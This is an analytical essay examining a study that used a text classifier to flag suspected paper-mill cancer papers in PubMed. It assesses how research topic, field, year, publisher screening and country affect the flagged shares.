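The retracted papers in the model's training set were most often about lung, liver, colorectal, gastric and brain cancer. The model could have learned to recognize these subjects as well as the paper-mill template. If "gastric cancer" appeared often in the retracted papers and rarely in the controls, for example, the phrase alone could raise a paper's score.

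*The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) mapped biomedical papers by the similarity of their abstracts. The map included 11,756 papers that PubMed listed as retracted and that still had intact abstracts. These were concentrated in areas such as cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA. In one such region 4.2% of papers were retracted, and in a smaller area within it 11.8% were. A model trained on papers from these areas will partly measure how close a paper is to their subjects.

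The ranking by cancer type only partly fits this explanation. Gastric and liver cancer were common in the training papers and have high flagged shares. Colorectal and brain cancer were also common, but neither is in the top three. The study's list of frequent types does not include bone cancer, and it puts lung cancer first, although lung cancer's flagged share is apparently below liver cancer's.

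The study's analysis of missed papers also seems at first to count against the explanation, because the model appears to have been worse at catching papers on the cancers most common in its training data. Gastric cancer made up 8% of the paper-mill papers the model missed, but only 4% of the papers in the two tests. For liver cancer the figures were 10% and 6%, and for lung and colorectal cancer 12% and 8%.

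But the comparison is misleading, because half of the test papers were controls, which could not be missed paper-mill papers. If none of the controls were about gastric cancer, gastric cancer would make up about 8% of the paper-mill papers in the tests, the same as its share of the misses. On the same assumption, liver cancer would make up 12% of the paper-mill papers and 10% of the misses, and lung cancer 16% and 12%, so the model would have missed slightly fewer liver and lung cancer papers than expected. The real figures depend on how many controls dealt with each cancer, so the analysis can't show that the model was worse at these subjects.

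How often the model flags genuine papers on each cancer matters more for the ranking. The two tests produced only 39 false positives, too few for Scancar and colleagues to find any pattern, so nobody has shown whether a genuine gastric cancer paper is more likely to be flagged than a genuine breast cancer paper.

### Bone cancer and reused templates

Bone cancer is the hardest of the three to explain, and Scancar and colleagues discuss only gastric and liver cancer. Osteosarcoma is too rare for the number of patients in China to be the reason, but China's share of the papers could be part of it, because a country can publish heavily on a rare disease. *A 10-year bibliometric analysis in the field of osteosarcoma treatment* found that China published more than twice as many papers as the United States between 2014 and 2023. It suggests that China's large population and a research evaluation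 system focused on publication numbers and impact factors may explain the difference.

The other possible explanation for bone cancer is the one Scancar and colleagues propose for gastric and liver cancer, that mills kept adapting their early templates in the same fields. The evidence for this is better for osteosarcoma than for gastric or liver cancer, because Lou and colleagues' cluster of similar osteosarcoma papers is what repeated use of a template would produce.

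Bielack and Palmerini, two clinicians who lead osteosarcoma study groups, found a similar pattern in retractions. In *A special jubilee* (2021), they analysed the first 100 eligible retracted osteosarcoma papers they found in PubMed. Of these, 98 were about laboratory findings, 59 concerned RNA, and 83 came from one Asian country, which they do not name. The papers had 91 different first authors in 52 cities, none with more than three retractions, and appeared in 54 journals.

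A supplier selling similar manuscripts to many customers could produce that spread of authors and cities, but a few dishonest laboratories would not. Separate groups following the same research trend might also choose similar subjects. Bielack and Palmerini call the papers "fake" in their title but accept that some may have contained honest mistakes. Their count includes papers retracted for any reason, not just those from paper mills.

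RNA research may account for much of bone cancer's high share. *Knowledge atlas and emerging trends on ncRNAs of osteosarcoma* found 2,960 original articles and 246 reviews on non-coding RNA in osteosarcoma from 2000 to 2021. China produced 70% of the combined total. Non-coding RNA was also a common subject of the retracted papers used to train the model, which may therefore match these articles to them whether or not a mill wrote them.

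One popular subject can substantially change the flagged share for a small field. In the extreme case that all 2,960 articles were in the corpus and the model flagged every one, they would make up 35% of the flagged bone cancer papers. Without them, the flagged share for bone cancer would fall from 21% to 15%, the top of the ordinary range. The real effect would be smaller if the model left many of them unflagged, but could be larger if researchers published many more between 2022 and 2024.

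Field size also affects how much template-based papers raise the flagged share. Adding 1,000 flagged papers would raise the share by about two percentage points for bone cancer, but by no more than about 0.6 points for lung cancer, which has at least 145,000 papers. A mill that produced the same number of papers on both cancers would therefore be much more visible in the bone cancer figures.

Templates don't explain why mills would have chosen osteosarcoma in the first place. The choice may have had little to do with the disease, since a manuscript about a microRNA in one tumour is easy to rewrite for another. Osteosarcoma may have been the subject of an early paper that got through peer review.

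## Laboratory research against population and care research

The share of papers flagged differs more between research areas than between most cancer types. Scancar and colleagues sorted the corpus by research area, and the model flagged more than 10% of papers in three areas and less than 2% in three others.

| Research area | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| Cancer biology and fundamental research | above 10% |
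| Treatment development or evaluation | above 10% |
| Diagnosis and prognosis | above 10% |
| Survivorship, supportive care and end of life | below 2% |
| Epidemiology and population studies | below 2% |
| Health systems, policy and implementation | below 2% |

Some papers count towards more than one of the three high shares, because a paper can carry several of these labels. For example, a study that suppresses a gene in liver cancer cells, proposes the gene as a drug target and links it to patients' survival could be labelled as cancer biology, treatment and prognosis. If the study were flagged, it would then count in all three areas.

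The treatment figure doesn't cover clinical trials, which the team left out of the corpus. Tests of drugs on cells and animals probably make up much of that area.

### A study design that fits a template

A common kind of laboratory paper is about what one gene does in one cancer. The researchers measure the gene's activity in tumours and in healthy tissue. They then use a short piece of RNA to knock the gene down in a cancer cell line, and give other cells from the same line a control sequence that should match no human gene. If the treated cells grow more slowly or die more often than the controls, the researchers conclude that the gene helps the cancer grow and might be a target for treatment. In the microRNA version, they raise or lower the level of a microRNA and name a gene that it acts on.

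A writer can turn one such paper into another by changing only the gene, the cancer and the cell line. The methods, the order of the figures, the conclusion and most of the abstract can stay the same. The abstract might read, "Gene A is overactive in cancer B. Knocking it down in cell line C reduced growth. Gene A may be a target for treating cancer B."

In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues searched for knockdown papers of this kind on 17 genes. They found 174 papers in 83 journals, and each paper was about a single cancer type. The typical gene had eight papers. NOB1 had 15, on cancers of the brain, breast, liver, lung, thyroid and several other organs.

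A gene that drives one tumour may well drive others, so that pattern isn't proof of anything. Park and colleagues had also picked most of the 17 genes because those genes appeared in papers already under suspicion. The techniques are cheap and widely available, so they suit both paper mills and honest hospital laboratories with small budgets.

A study of palliative care in one region is probably harder to recycle. A writer would have to change much more than three names, because the setting, patients and local health system shape both its research question and its results.

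### Retractions on a map of abstracts

Retracted papers cluster around cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA on the map of PubMed abstracts by González-Márquez and colleagues. This gives some support to the idea that paper mills concentrate on laboratory topics. The team used a language model to turn each of about 21 million abstracts into 768 numbers, then reduced those numbers to a point on the map. They did not use retraction status to place the points.

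The team read 25 randomly chosen, non-retracted papers from one small research area where journals had retracted about one paper in nine. The titles were variations on "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma", and the papers had similar structures and figures. Twenty-four of the 25 had authors at Chinese hospitals.

After the analysis, the Retraction Watch database became public, and it contained another 3,572 retracted papers that were not marked as retracted in PubMed. Most of them lay in the areas of the map that González-Márquez and colleagues had already identified as suspicious, which supports their analysis.

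The map and the QUT model's training both rely on known retractions and probably share some papers, so they are not independent. Both reflect where people have looked for fraud and found problems. If investigators mostly examine microRNA papers, retractions will cluster there even if mills also produce many papers on other topics.

### Errors that do not depend on wording

Laboratory papers also contain details that outsiders can check without judging the prose. Gene experiments rely on nucleotide reagents, which are short stretches of DNA or RNA whose sequence determines which gene they match. A paper normally prints each sequence beside the name of its supposed target. A computer can check whether the two agree by comparing the sequence with the human genome, which nobody can do by eye.

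Labbé, Grima and colleagues (2019) presented the tool Seek & Blastn in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*. The tool extracts the nucleotide sequences from a paper, predicts what each one matches and compares the result with the paper's own description. People then check the mismatches by hand.

Park and colleagues ran the tool on more than 11,700 papers and confirmed errors in 712 of them. These papers contained 1,535 wrong reagents:

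- 1,030 (67%) matched a different gene or sequence from the one named.
- 416 (27%) supposedly targeted a human gene but matched none.
- 89 (6%) were supposedly inactive controls but matched a human gene.

Any of these errors can undermine an experiment. For example, if a reagent matches the wrong gene, the researchers have measured or suppressed something other than what they report.

The same wrong control sequence appears in 31 of the 75 knockdown papers with errors. It probably suppresses TPD52L2, one of the 17 genes in the search. Some papers therefore report the effects of suppressing TPD52L2, while others use a supposedly inactive control that probably suppresses the same gene.

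The QUT team checked its model on 873 papers that had errors like these or used cell lines that were misidentified or impossible to verify.

| Papers with reported problems | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Oste and colleagues' papers, from a study of unverifiable cell lines | 130 of 193 (67%) |
| Park and colleagues' papers with wrong sequences | 425 of 567 (75%) |
| Pathmendra and colleagues' papers from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene* | 75 of 113 (66%) |
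| All three groups | 630 of 873 (72%) |

A wrong sequence can't have caused a flag directly, because papers give their sequences in the methods section or supplementary files, not in the title or abstract.

The choice of papers depended partly on wording, though. Park and colleagues found some of them by searching PubMed for articles similar to known suspect ones, which favours papers with similar abstracts. Those targeted searches produced at most 157 of the 712 papers with errors. The rest came from screening two journals, *Gene* and *Oncology Reports*, regardless of wording.

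Another problem is that *Oncology Reports* published 436 of the 712 papers, and so at least half of the 567 that the QUT team tested. Its publisher, Spandidos, was also the second most common publisher among the retracted papers used to train the model. The model flagged 38% of all Spandidos cancer papers, so for many of the tested papers, 38% is a fairer baseline than the 9.87% for the whole corpus. The 75% is still about twice as high, so the check supports the model, but less strongly than a comparison with the whole corpus would suggest.

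A wrong sequence also doesn't always point to a mill. In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) list several innocent causes, including copy-and-paste mistakes and confusion between genes with similar names. A laboratory can also copy a reagent, along with its error, from an earlier paper, which could explain some of the repeated use of the TPD52L2 control. Pathmendra, Park and colleagues found wrong sequences in 18% of 500 papers in *Molecular Cancer* and 40% of 52 *Oncogene* papers on microRNA or circular RNA.

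Some of the cell line problems are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Oste and colleagues found papers reporting unverifiable lines from named cell banks whose online catalogues did not list them. Richardson's *Non-verifiable cell lines* (2024) describes a 2021 stomach cancer paper that reports separate experiments on BGC-803 and BSG-823, neither of which anyone can trace, alongside the similarly named BGC-823 and MGC-803. Richardson, who worked on the study with Oste, thinks the names began as typing errors and spread because paper mills check facts poorly, though he accepts that the lines could exist.

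All of this evidence concerns laboratory papers. A patient survey has no nucleotide sequence or cell line to check, so the 873 papers can't show whether the model works in research areas where it flagged only a small share of papers.

### What the model may miss outside the laboratory

A low flagged share could mean that an area has few mill papers, or that the model was never trained on the templates mills use there. The second explanation is plausible because cancer biology and cancer therapy were the most common fields among the retracted papers used for training, followed by diagnosis, and these were also the three areas with flagged shares above 10%.

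Laboratory fraud is also easier to catch. An expert can spot the same photograph of cells in two papers, but an invented table of survey answers contains much less evidence of fraud. The external test does not solve this problem, because image experts compiled its list of suspected mill papers. The model's 87% sensitivity in both tests therefore applies mainly to laboratory research.

The control papers could have made this problem worse. A third of them came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which have national cancer registries and a strong tradition of population research. If registry studies were common among the controls and rare among the retracted papers, the model may have learned to treat epidemiological language as a sign of a genuine paper.

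Scancar and colleagues found that epidemiology papers were slightly overrepresented among the mill papers the model missed. The model's weakness on epidemiology could be larger than it looks if they compared the misses with all the test papers, including controls, as they did for cancer types. If epidemiology is common among the Nordic controls but rare among the mill papers, even a small excess among the misses would mean that the model missed a large share of the mills' epidemiology papers.

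How much this matters depends on the model's sensitivity in epidemiology (the share of mill papers it flags), which nobody has measured separately. If the model flagged 2% of epidemiology papers with no false positives, mill papers would make up 2.3% of the field at a sensitivity of 87%, but 10% at a sensitivity of 20%.

False positives among laboratory papers could also widen the gap. If mill papers were equally common in every area and the model caught them equally well, it would have to flag at least 8% of genuine laboratory papers by mistake to produce a gap of eight percentage points. An 8% error rate is nearly twice the rate in the internal test. A lower rate would be enough if the model also missed more mill papers in epidemiology.

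QUT's press release listed the molecular biology of cancer and early laboratory research among the areas where the problem is worst. That may well be right, since such papers are easy to recycle and retractions are concentrated in these areas. But the flagged shares can't show how large the difference is.

### Formulaic papers from public health databases

Population research can follow a template too. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked at papers based on NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its data are free to download, and the latest round has more than 700 variables. They searched for papers that linked one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, such as depression, and found 341 from 2014 to October 2024.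 The number averaged four a year up to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Here a writer can swap the factor, the condition and the survey years. The 341 papers covered 169 factors and 138 conditions, which makes 23,322 possible pairings. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 1,170 of those would look significant by chance even if no factor was related to any condition (a calculation from the paper's counts).

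Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. After Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, 15 of the 28 findings were no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that the right number of hypotheses to correct for is debatable. They also found two papers linking the same measure of inflammation to diabetes. The survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020, but one paper used only 2003 to 2018 and the other only 2017 to 2020. Researchers can easily get a publishable finding if they choose the years after seeing the results.

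One researcher with a statistics package and a language model could produce many such papers without inventing data or using a paper mill. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, think both individuals and mills may be responsible.

There is some direct evidence of mills. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, reports that *Frontiers in Medicine* rejected 60 NHANES manuscripts submitted in 2024, 19 of them solely because of evidence that they came from paper mills. Outsiders can't check the journal's judgement because it keeps the warning signs it looks for secret so that mills can't avoid them.

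The practice extends beyond one survey. Nature's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (2025) described an analysis that found thousands of formulaic papers using data from five large health databases.

These papers are only a possible example of what the QUT screen misses. Many are about conditions other than cancer, and Scancar and colleagues did not test the model on them as a group. A model trained largely on retracted laboratory papers would probably leave most of them unflagged, because their abstracts describe survey participants and odds ratios instead of genes and cell lines.

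These papers are unlikely to have changed the overall result much, because the 190 from 2024 cover all diseases, whereas the corpus has about 170,000 cancer papers for a single year in the early 2020s. They could matter more within cancer epidemiology, which is a much smaller field, and in the years after the screen ended. Byrne and Stender expect authors and mills to move to other datasets once they have exhausted one.

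## The rise from 1999 to 2022 and the levelling off since

The model flagged around 1% of cancer papers from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues count the rise as indirect support for the model, because it coincides with the known growth of paper mills.

The exact peak share is unclear. QUT's press release puts it at "over 16 per cent in 2022", but the only yearly fraction in the BMJ article's text is 26,457 of 171,656 papers (15.4%), for an unnamed year. If that year is 2022, the release overstates the peak, but both figures could be right if it is a neighbouring year. The downloadable data behind the article's chart of yearly counts would settle the question.

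### More cancer papers, and a larger share flagged

The number of flagged papers would have risen even if their share of all papers had stayed the same, because researchers publish far more than they used to. STM, the academic publishers' trade association, reports in *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) that the world's output of articles, reviews and conference papers grew from 3.9 million to 5.7 million in the five years to 2024.

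The BMJ article's text doesn't give yearly totals for the corpus, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The corpus averages about 102,000 papers a year, and one year in the early 2020s had 171,656. If the total grew by a steady percentage each year, it was roughly 45,000 in 1999. The number of cancer papers would then have grown about fourfold, while the flagged share grew about fifteenfold.

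| Scenario for the early 2020s | Flagged papers in a year |
|---|---|
| Publishing grows, share stays at 1% | about 1,700 |
| Share rises to 15.4%, publishing stays at 45,000 papers | about 6,900 |
| Both grow, as they did | 26,457 |

Growth in publishing multiplied the effect of the rising share, but could have produced only a small part of the increase alone.

### The exponential fit

Scancar and colleagues report that the yearly count followed an exponential trend from 1999 to 2022, with an R² of 0.92. An exponential trend grows by the same percentage every year. R² is the share of the variation in the counts that the trend explains, and 1 would be a perfect fit.

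Almost any smoothly rising curve will have a high R² when the data rise this much. For a count that grew by exactly 19% a year for 24 years, even a straight line would have an R² of about 0.8. The R² of 0.92 therefore shows that the count rose steeply, but it is weak evidence that the growth rate was constant.

The study's totals suggest that growth in the number of flagged papers was probably already slowing before 2022. If the count had grown at a constant percentage rate from 450 in 1999 (1% of 45,000) to 26,457 in 2022, it would add up to about 161,000 papers. The real total for those years must be at least 208,000, because the model flagged 261,245 papers altogether and neither 2023 nor 2024 exceeded the 2022 peak. Starting from 1,200 flagged papers instead of 450 would raise the sum only to about 202,000, so the middle years must have had more flagged papers than constant growth would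 give. This calculation treats 26,457 as the 2022 count, but a peak of 28,000 leads to the same conclusion.

The growth had to slow eventually, because the flagged share rose fifteenfold in two decades and would have passed 100% before 2040 at that pace.

### How far to trust the low share in the early years

The model flagged about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, and most of those could be mistakes. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the controls in the external test, so it would flag nearly 1% of papers even in a literature with no mill papers. If that error rate applied to those years, about 87% of the flagged papers would be genuine. Some may be papers that mills later copied.

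The model may also have missed mill papers from this period. Most of its retracted examples date from 2013 to 2023, with a peak in 2022, and the mill papers in the external test start in 2010. Neither test therefore measured how well the model recognises mill papers from years such as 2003.

Scancar and colleagues' analysis of missed papers suggests the model performs worse on older papers. Papers from 2014 made up 12% of the 433 mill papers it missed, but 3% of all the papers in the two tests. For 2015, the figures were 13% and 5%.

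About 52 of the missed papers came from 2014, and the tests contained about 200 papers from that year. As with the cancer types, that total includes controls, but the excess of missed papers is too large for the controls to explain. Even if all 200 were mill papers, the model would have missed about a quarter of them, twice its overall miss rate of 13%. If half were controls, it would have missed about half of the mill papers.

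Poor detection of older papers would make the rise look steeper than it was, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose the model never flagged a genuine paper and caught only 20% of mill papers in the early 2000s. A flagged share of 1% would then mean that 5% of papers came from mills. A flagged share of 15.4%, at the tested sensitivity of 87%, would mean that about 18% did. For the true share to have been 18% all along, the model would have had to miss more than 94% of the early mill papers.

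The choice of controls could also have exaggerated the rise. The team chose controls by country and journal, but the article doesn't mention matching them to the mill papers by year. If many of the controls were older than the mill papers, the model may have learned to treat dated vocabulary as a sign of a genuine paper. It would then be more likely to flag genuine recent papers than genuine old ones, especially recent papers on subjects such as microRNA that few people studied in the early 2000s.

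### The rise came before chatbots

The flagged count peaked in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, according to *Delving Into PubMed Records*. These dates don't fit the claim by the news site Future Campus, in *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research*, that the rate of flagged papers has been "rising massively since the arrival of easily-accessible Large Language Models".

Publication delays make the claim even less plausible. Authors may write a paper six to twelve months before a journal publishes it, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025). Hardly any papers published in 2022 could have been written with ChatGPT. Even in 2023, just over 1% of papers contained words typical of chatbots, according to a 2024 study by Gray, cited in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). That count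 misses AI-assisted papers without those words, but it doesn't show a sudden large increase.

Scancar and colleagues suggest three reasons the count stopped rising: publishers and researchers acted against paper mills, the mills moved to new templates after the rise of AI, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

### Publishers' screening and the Hindawi closures

Publishers were paying more attention to paper mills by 2023. At Taylor & Francis, none of the 175 ethics cases that reached the integrity team in 2019 concerned mills. In 2023 the team had almost 4,000 cases, and half of them concerned mills, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*. The cases include both submissions and published papers, so they don't show how many fakes the publisher stopped.

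Shared screening came too late to explain much of the change in 2023. In May 2022, the publishers' association launched its STM Integrity Hub, which lets publishers share detection tools. The hub's paper-mill detection tool followed in April 2023, according to UK CORI's *STM Integrity Hub Collaborative Tools 4* (2023). Papers come out six to twelve months after they are written, so many of those published in 2023 had probably been submitted before the tool launched.

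The hub also detects few papers compared with the number the model flagged. More than 35 publishers use it to screen about 125,000 papers a month, and it detects around 1,000 suspect papers among them, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). That is 0.8% of the papers screened, or about 12,000 a year across all subjects. The model flagged more than twice as many published papers in cancer research alone. Authors can also send a rejected manuscript to a journal that doesn't screen.

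Some publishers started using their own systems earlier. STM describes one that set up an integrity team in 2016 and, in 2021, added auditors who look for networks of suspect submissions across journals. Such work could have slowed the growth before 2022, but the STM report doesn't give the number of cancer papers stopped.

Events at Hindawi fit the timing better. Wiley bought the publisher in 2021, and in 2023 Hindawi announced that it would retract 8,000 articles because of paper-mill activity. The total has since passed 11,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers*. In May 2023 Hindawi closed four journals that it called "heavily compromised by paper mills". Wiley later closed another 19 former Hindawi journals but distinguished those closures from the first four, according to CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover*.

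The retractions can't have lowered the flagged count much. PubMed keeps retracted papers, and the QUT team removed the retraction notices from its corpus but not the papers. Closing a journal could lower the count because it stops new papers from appearing there.

Two of the four journals, *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* and the *Journal of Healthcare Engineering*, have 1,058 and 1,027 retracted articles, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*. If all of these had been flagged cancer papers from 2022, losing the two journals would have cut that year's flagged count by about 8%. The real effect must have been smaller, since neither journal specialised in cancer, but it could still have contributed to a slight decline. Hindawi papers were also prominent in the training data, so the model was probably good at recognising the kind of paper these journals published.

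Mills can move to other journals, though. In August 2024 the editors of *International Wound Journal*, a Wiley title that never belonged to Hindawi, attributed a rise in submissions partly to mills. Wiley has since retracted hundreds of the journal's papers. If mills did move, the closures would have reduced the flagged count only temporarily.

### New templates and AI-written manuscripts

A mill that uses a chatbot to write each abstract no longer needs to reuse sentences, so the screening model might miss papers it would have caught in 2020. Scancar and colleagues expect generative AI to make automated detection harder.

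*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) tracked word use in more than 15 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Based on style words that suddenly became more frequent after chatbots appeared, it estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* puts the share of LLM-assisted papers across all fields at around 10% or slightly more.

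Cancer journals may receive more AI text. The American Association for Cancer Research found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024, according to the *Nature* passage in Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Many of those manuscripts would have been published in 2025 or not at all.

These figures make AI a better explanation for 2024 than for 2023. Mills may have adopted chatbots faster than other authors because they make money from writing quickly, but nobody has measured this. Honest authors also use chatbots, which might make their abstracts look more or less like the retracted papers. Researchers could test the effect of chatbot editing by having a chatbot rewrite abstracts from known mill papers and counting how many the model still flags.

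Mills could also produce papers unlike those the model was trained on by changing the kind of study they sold. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined papers based on 36 health datasets and found signs of paper-mill exploitation in nine, including NHANES and UK Biobank. Papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than a forecast from earlier trends, and formulaic titles became more common.

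This growth began just as the flagged cancer count stopped rising, which would fit a shift from gene experiments to database studies. The two trends could also be unrelated. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, attribute the increase in such papers to open data, automated analysis, more computing power and generative AI, none of which requires a paper mill. The nine datasets also cover far more than cancer, so the extra papers can't simply be added to the flagged count.

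The model could have become less effective even if mills changed nothing in response to AI. Publishers often take years to retract a paper, so the training data contain few examples of what mills began selling in 2023 and 2024. The retracted examples and the flagged papers both peak in 2022. Mill activity could have produced both peaks, but a model that is best at detecting mill papers from 2022 would also flag the most papers from that year.

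### Delays in PubMed listing

The team downloaded PubMed in March 2025, when some papers from 2024 were probably still missing. Missing papers are a much weaker explanation for the levelling off in 2023, because papers from that year were already more than a year old.

Papers not yet listed in PubMed lower the flagged count, but they lower the flagged share only if flagged papers take longer to be listed than others. Suppose journals published 180,000 cancer papers in a year and the model would flag 27,000 of them, or 15%. If PubMed had listed only 90% of both the flagged and the unflagged papers, the model would flag 24,300 of 162,000, still 15%.

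For delays alone to lower the share from 16% to 15%, about 7% of flagged papers would have to be missing while every other paper was already listed. This is possible, since flagged papers are concentrated at certain publishers and some may send their records late, but Scancar and colleagues offer no evidence of it. If the share really fell after 2022, as QUT implies by describing a peak that year in its press release, ordinary delays can't be the whole explanation.

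### What data for 2025 and 2026 would have to show

Downloading PubMed again would test whether delay explains the levelling off, because the missing papers from 2023 and 2024 should have appeared by now. To distinguish the effect of publishers' action from that of new templates, researchers would also need signs of fabrication that don't depend on an abstract's wording, such as wrong gene sequences and duplicated images.

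| Explanation | Flagged papers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' action | The share falls, especially in journals that introduced screening | Wrong sequences and duplicated images become rarer across the literature |
| New templates | The share stays level or falls | These errors remain common, and a model trained on newer mill papers flags many that the old one missed |
| PubMed delays | Counts for 2023 and 2024 rise in a new download, while the shares barely change | No change in the rate of errors |

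A shift to database studies would complicate this test. Such papers have no gene sequences or cell photographs, so both kinds of error would become rarer even if mills sold as many papers as before. Researchers would need to check other things, such as whether an analysis uses all the available survey years.

Invented references, a warning sign that can appear in any type of paper, have become much more common. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that about 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The increase doesn't show that mills are growing, because careless use of a chatbot can produce invented references as easily as a mill can. Publishers' screening is evidently still missing an error that a database search could catch.

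## Which countries the flagged papers came from

The model flagged 36% of cancer papers with a first author in China, the highest share that Scancar and colleagues report for any country. They give the result as "177 907 of 497 672 flagged papers", but the larger number is the total of all cancer papers in the corpus with a first author in China, flagged or not.

| First-author country | Papers in the corpus | Flagged count | Flagged share | Share of all flagged papers |
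|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 497,672 | 177,907 | 36% | 68% |
| Iran | 33,935 | 6,801 | 20% | 2.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 10,308 | 1,607 | 16% | 0.6% |
| Egypt | 14,618 | 2,229 | 15% | 0.9% |
| Pakistan | 6,578 | 883 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Malaysia | 6,615 | 870 | 13% | 0.3% |
| United States | about 525,000 | 10,511 | 2% | 4.0% |
| Everything except China | 2,149,799 | 83,338 | 3.9% | 32% |

The last column, the last row and the US total are calculated from the study's counts. The US total is rough because the study rounds the share to 2%.

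Papers from China made up 19% of the corpus but 68% of the flagged papers. The screen flagged Chinese papers at about nine times the rate of papers from elsewhere.

When countries are ranked by number of flagged papers instead of by share, the United States moves from the bottom of the table to second place, with more than Iran and Egypt combined. The five countries with the highest shares after China account for less than 5% of all flagged papers. About 60,000 flagged papers, or 23%, came from places for which the article's text gives no figures. Australia is one of them, with 764 according to Future Campus.

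Wrongly flagged papers make up more of a country's total when the model flagged a smaller share of its papers. If the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of genuine papers from every country, which was its error rate in the external test, about 43% of the flagged US papers would be genuine, compared with 3% of the Iranian ones and 1.5% of the Chinese ones. These figures would change if the model wrongly flags genuine papers from some countries more often, for instance because of Chinese authors' English.

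Publication dates also affect the ranking. The flagged share rose steeply over the period, so a country that took up cancer research recently will tend to have a higher share than one whose papers go back to 1999. A country whose papers all came from the early 2020s and were flagged at the average rate for those years would have a share of about 15%, close to the figures for Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia. But that average includes Chinese papers and must have been lower for other countries, so timing probably explains only part of those four shares, and it can't explain China's 36%.

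### What the first author's country hides

Counting only the first author's country probably lowers the US figure a lot and the Chinese figure very little. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found 3,251 with at least one US affiliation, but only 1,697 that listed the United States first. Of the 564 retractions with both US and Chinese affiliations, 529 listed China first.

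Saudi Arabia and Pakistan are harder to judge. Only 14% of the 1,606 retractions with a Saudi affiliation and 16% of those with a Pakistani affiliation had no foreign co-authors, compared with 91% for China. If flagged cancer papers follow the same pattern, the Saudi count of 1,607 leaves out many papers on which a Saudi researcher was a later author, and includes many with co-authors abroad.

A mill may also have customers in many countries. Abalkina (2021), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, studied International Publisher, a Moscow company that advertised online places on author lists. She compared 1,009 of its offers with published papers, looking for matches in title, year, number of authors for sale and the journal's country. At least 434 papers matched well enough to suggest a link, and *How to fight fake papers* gives 451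 for the published version of the study. Scancar and colleagues cite her finding that the mill had sold to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries.

A place in the author list cost between 180 and 5,000 euros, depending on the journal and the position, and first place cost the most. The first author's country on a paper from a mill like this may therefore be the country of the customer who paid the most. Job advertisements suggest that the company had manuscripts written in Ukraine. Its offers covered economics, law, education and engineering as well as medicine, so the study is better evidence of how mills trade across borders than of where fake cancer papers come from.

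National figures also don't show differences within a country. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* found clusters of retractions in Shandong, Jiangsu, Anhui, Henan and Shanghai. Jining First People's Hospital, in Shandong, had more than 5% of its 2014–2024 output retracted, according to Slashdot's *Research Reveals Data on Which Institutions Are Retraction Hotspots*. The national figure of 36% could therefore be an average of institutions with very few flagged papers and others with many.

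### Publication requirements and rewards

The best-supported explanation for China's share is that hospitals expect doctors to publish research. Caixin Global (2021) explains that doctors typically need papers for promotion but are too busy treating patients to do the research. This makes them likely customers for paper mills. Sami (2026) reports in *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, also sees China's mills mainly as a product of incentives.

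Retractions fit this account. The Retraction Watch database listed 1,182 retracted paper-mill papers by June 2022. About 97% of the 1,182 came from China, and 77% had a first author at a hospital. In *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, all 204 retractions linked to mills or paid third parties came from China, 186 of them from hospitals. However, 151 of the 204 were part of mass retractions, so a few publishers' investigations strongly affected this result. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports a similar pattern for papers retracted for any reason. Of 887 papers, 756 came from China, and 731 of those came from hospitals.

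Some disciplinary cases link the use of a paper mill directly to career advancement. One hospital found that two of its doctors had paid a mill to submit a 2022 paper on elbow arthritis. The hospital revoked the professional title that the first author had gained through the misconduct and reclaimed the research reward and publication fee, according to a notice from China's National Health Commission.

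The QUT study doesn't separate hospitals from universities, although the affiliations in PubMed would make this possible. If promotion rules for doctors explain the Chinese figure, the model should have flagged papers from Chinese hospitals much more often than papers from Chinese research institutes that don't treat patients. The comparison would need to be between papers on the same subjects, since hospitals may publish more on gastric and liver cancer, which have high flagged shares in the corpus as a whole.

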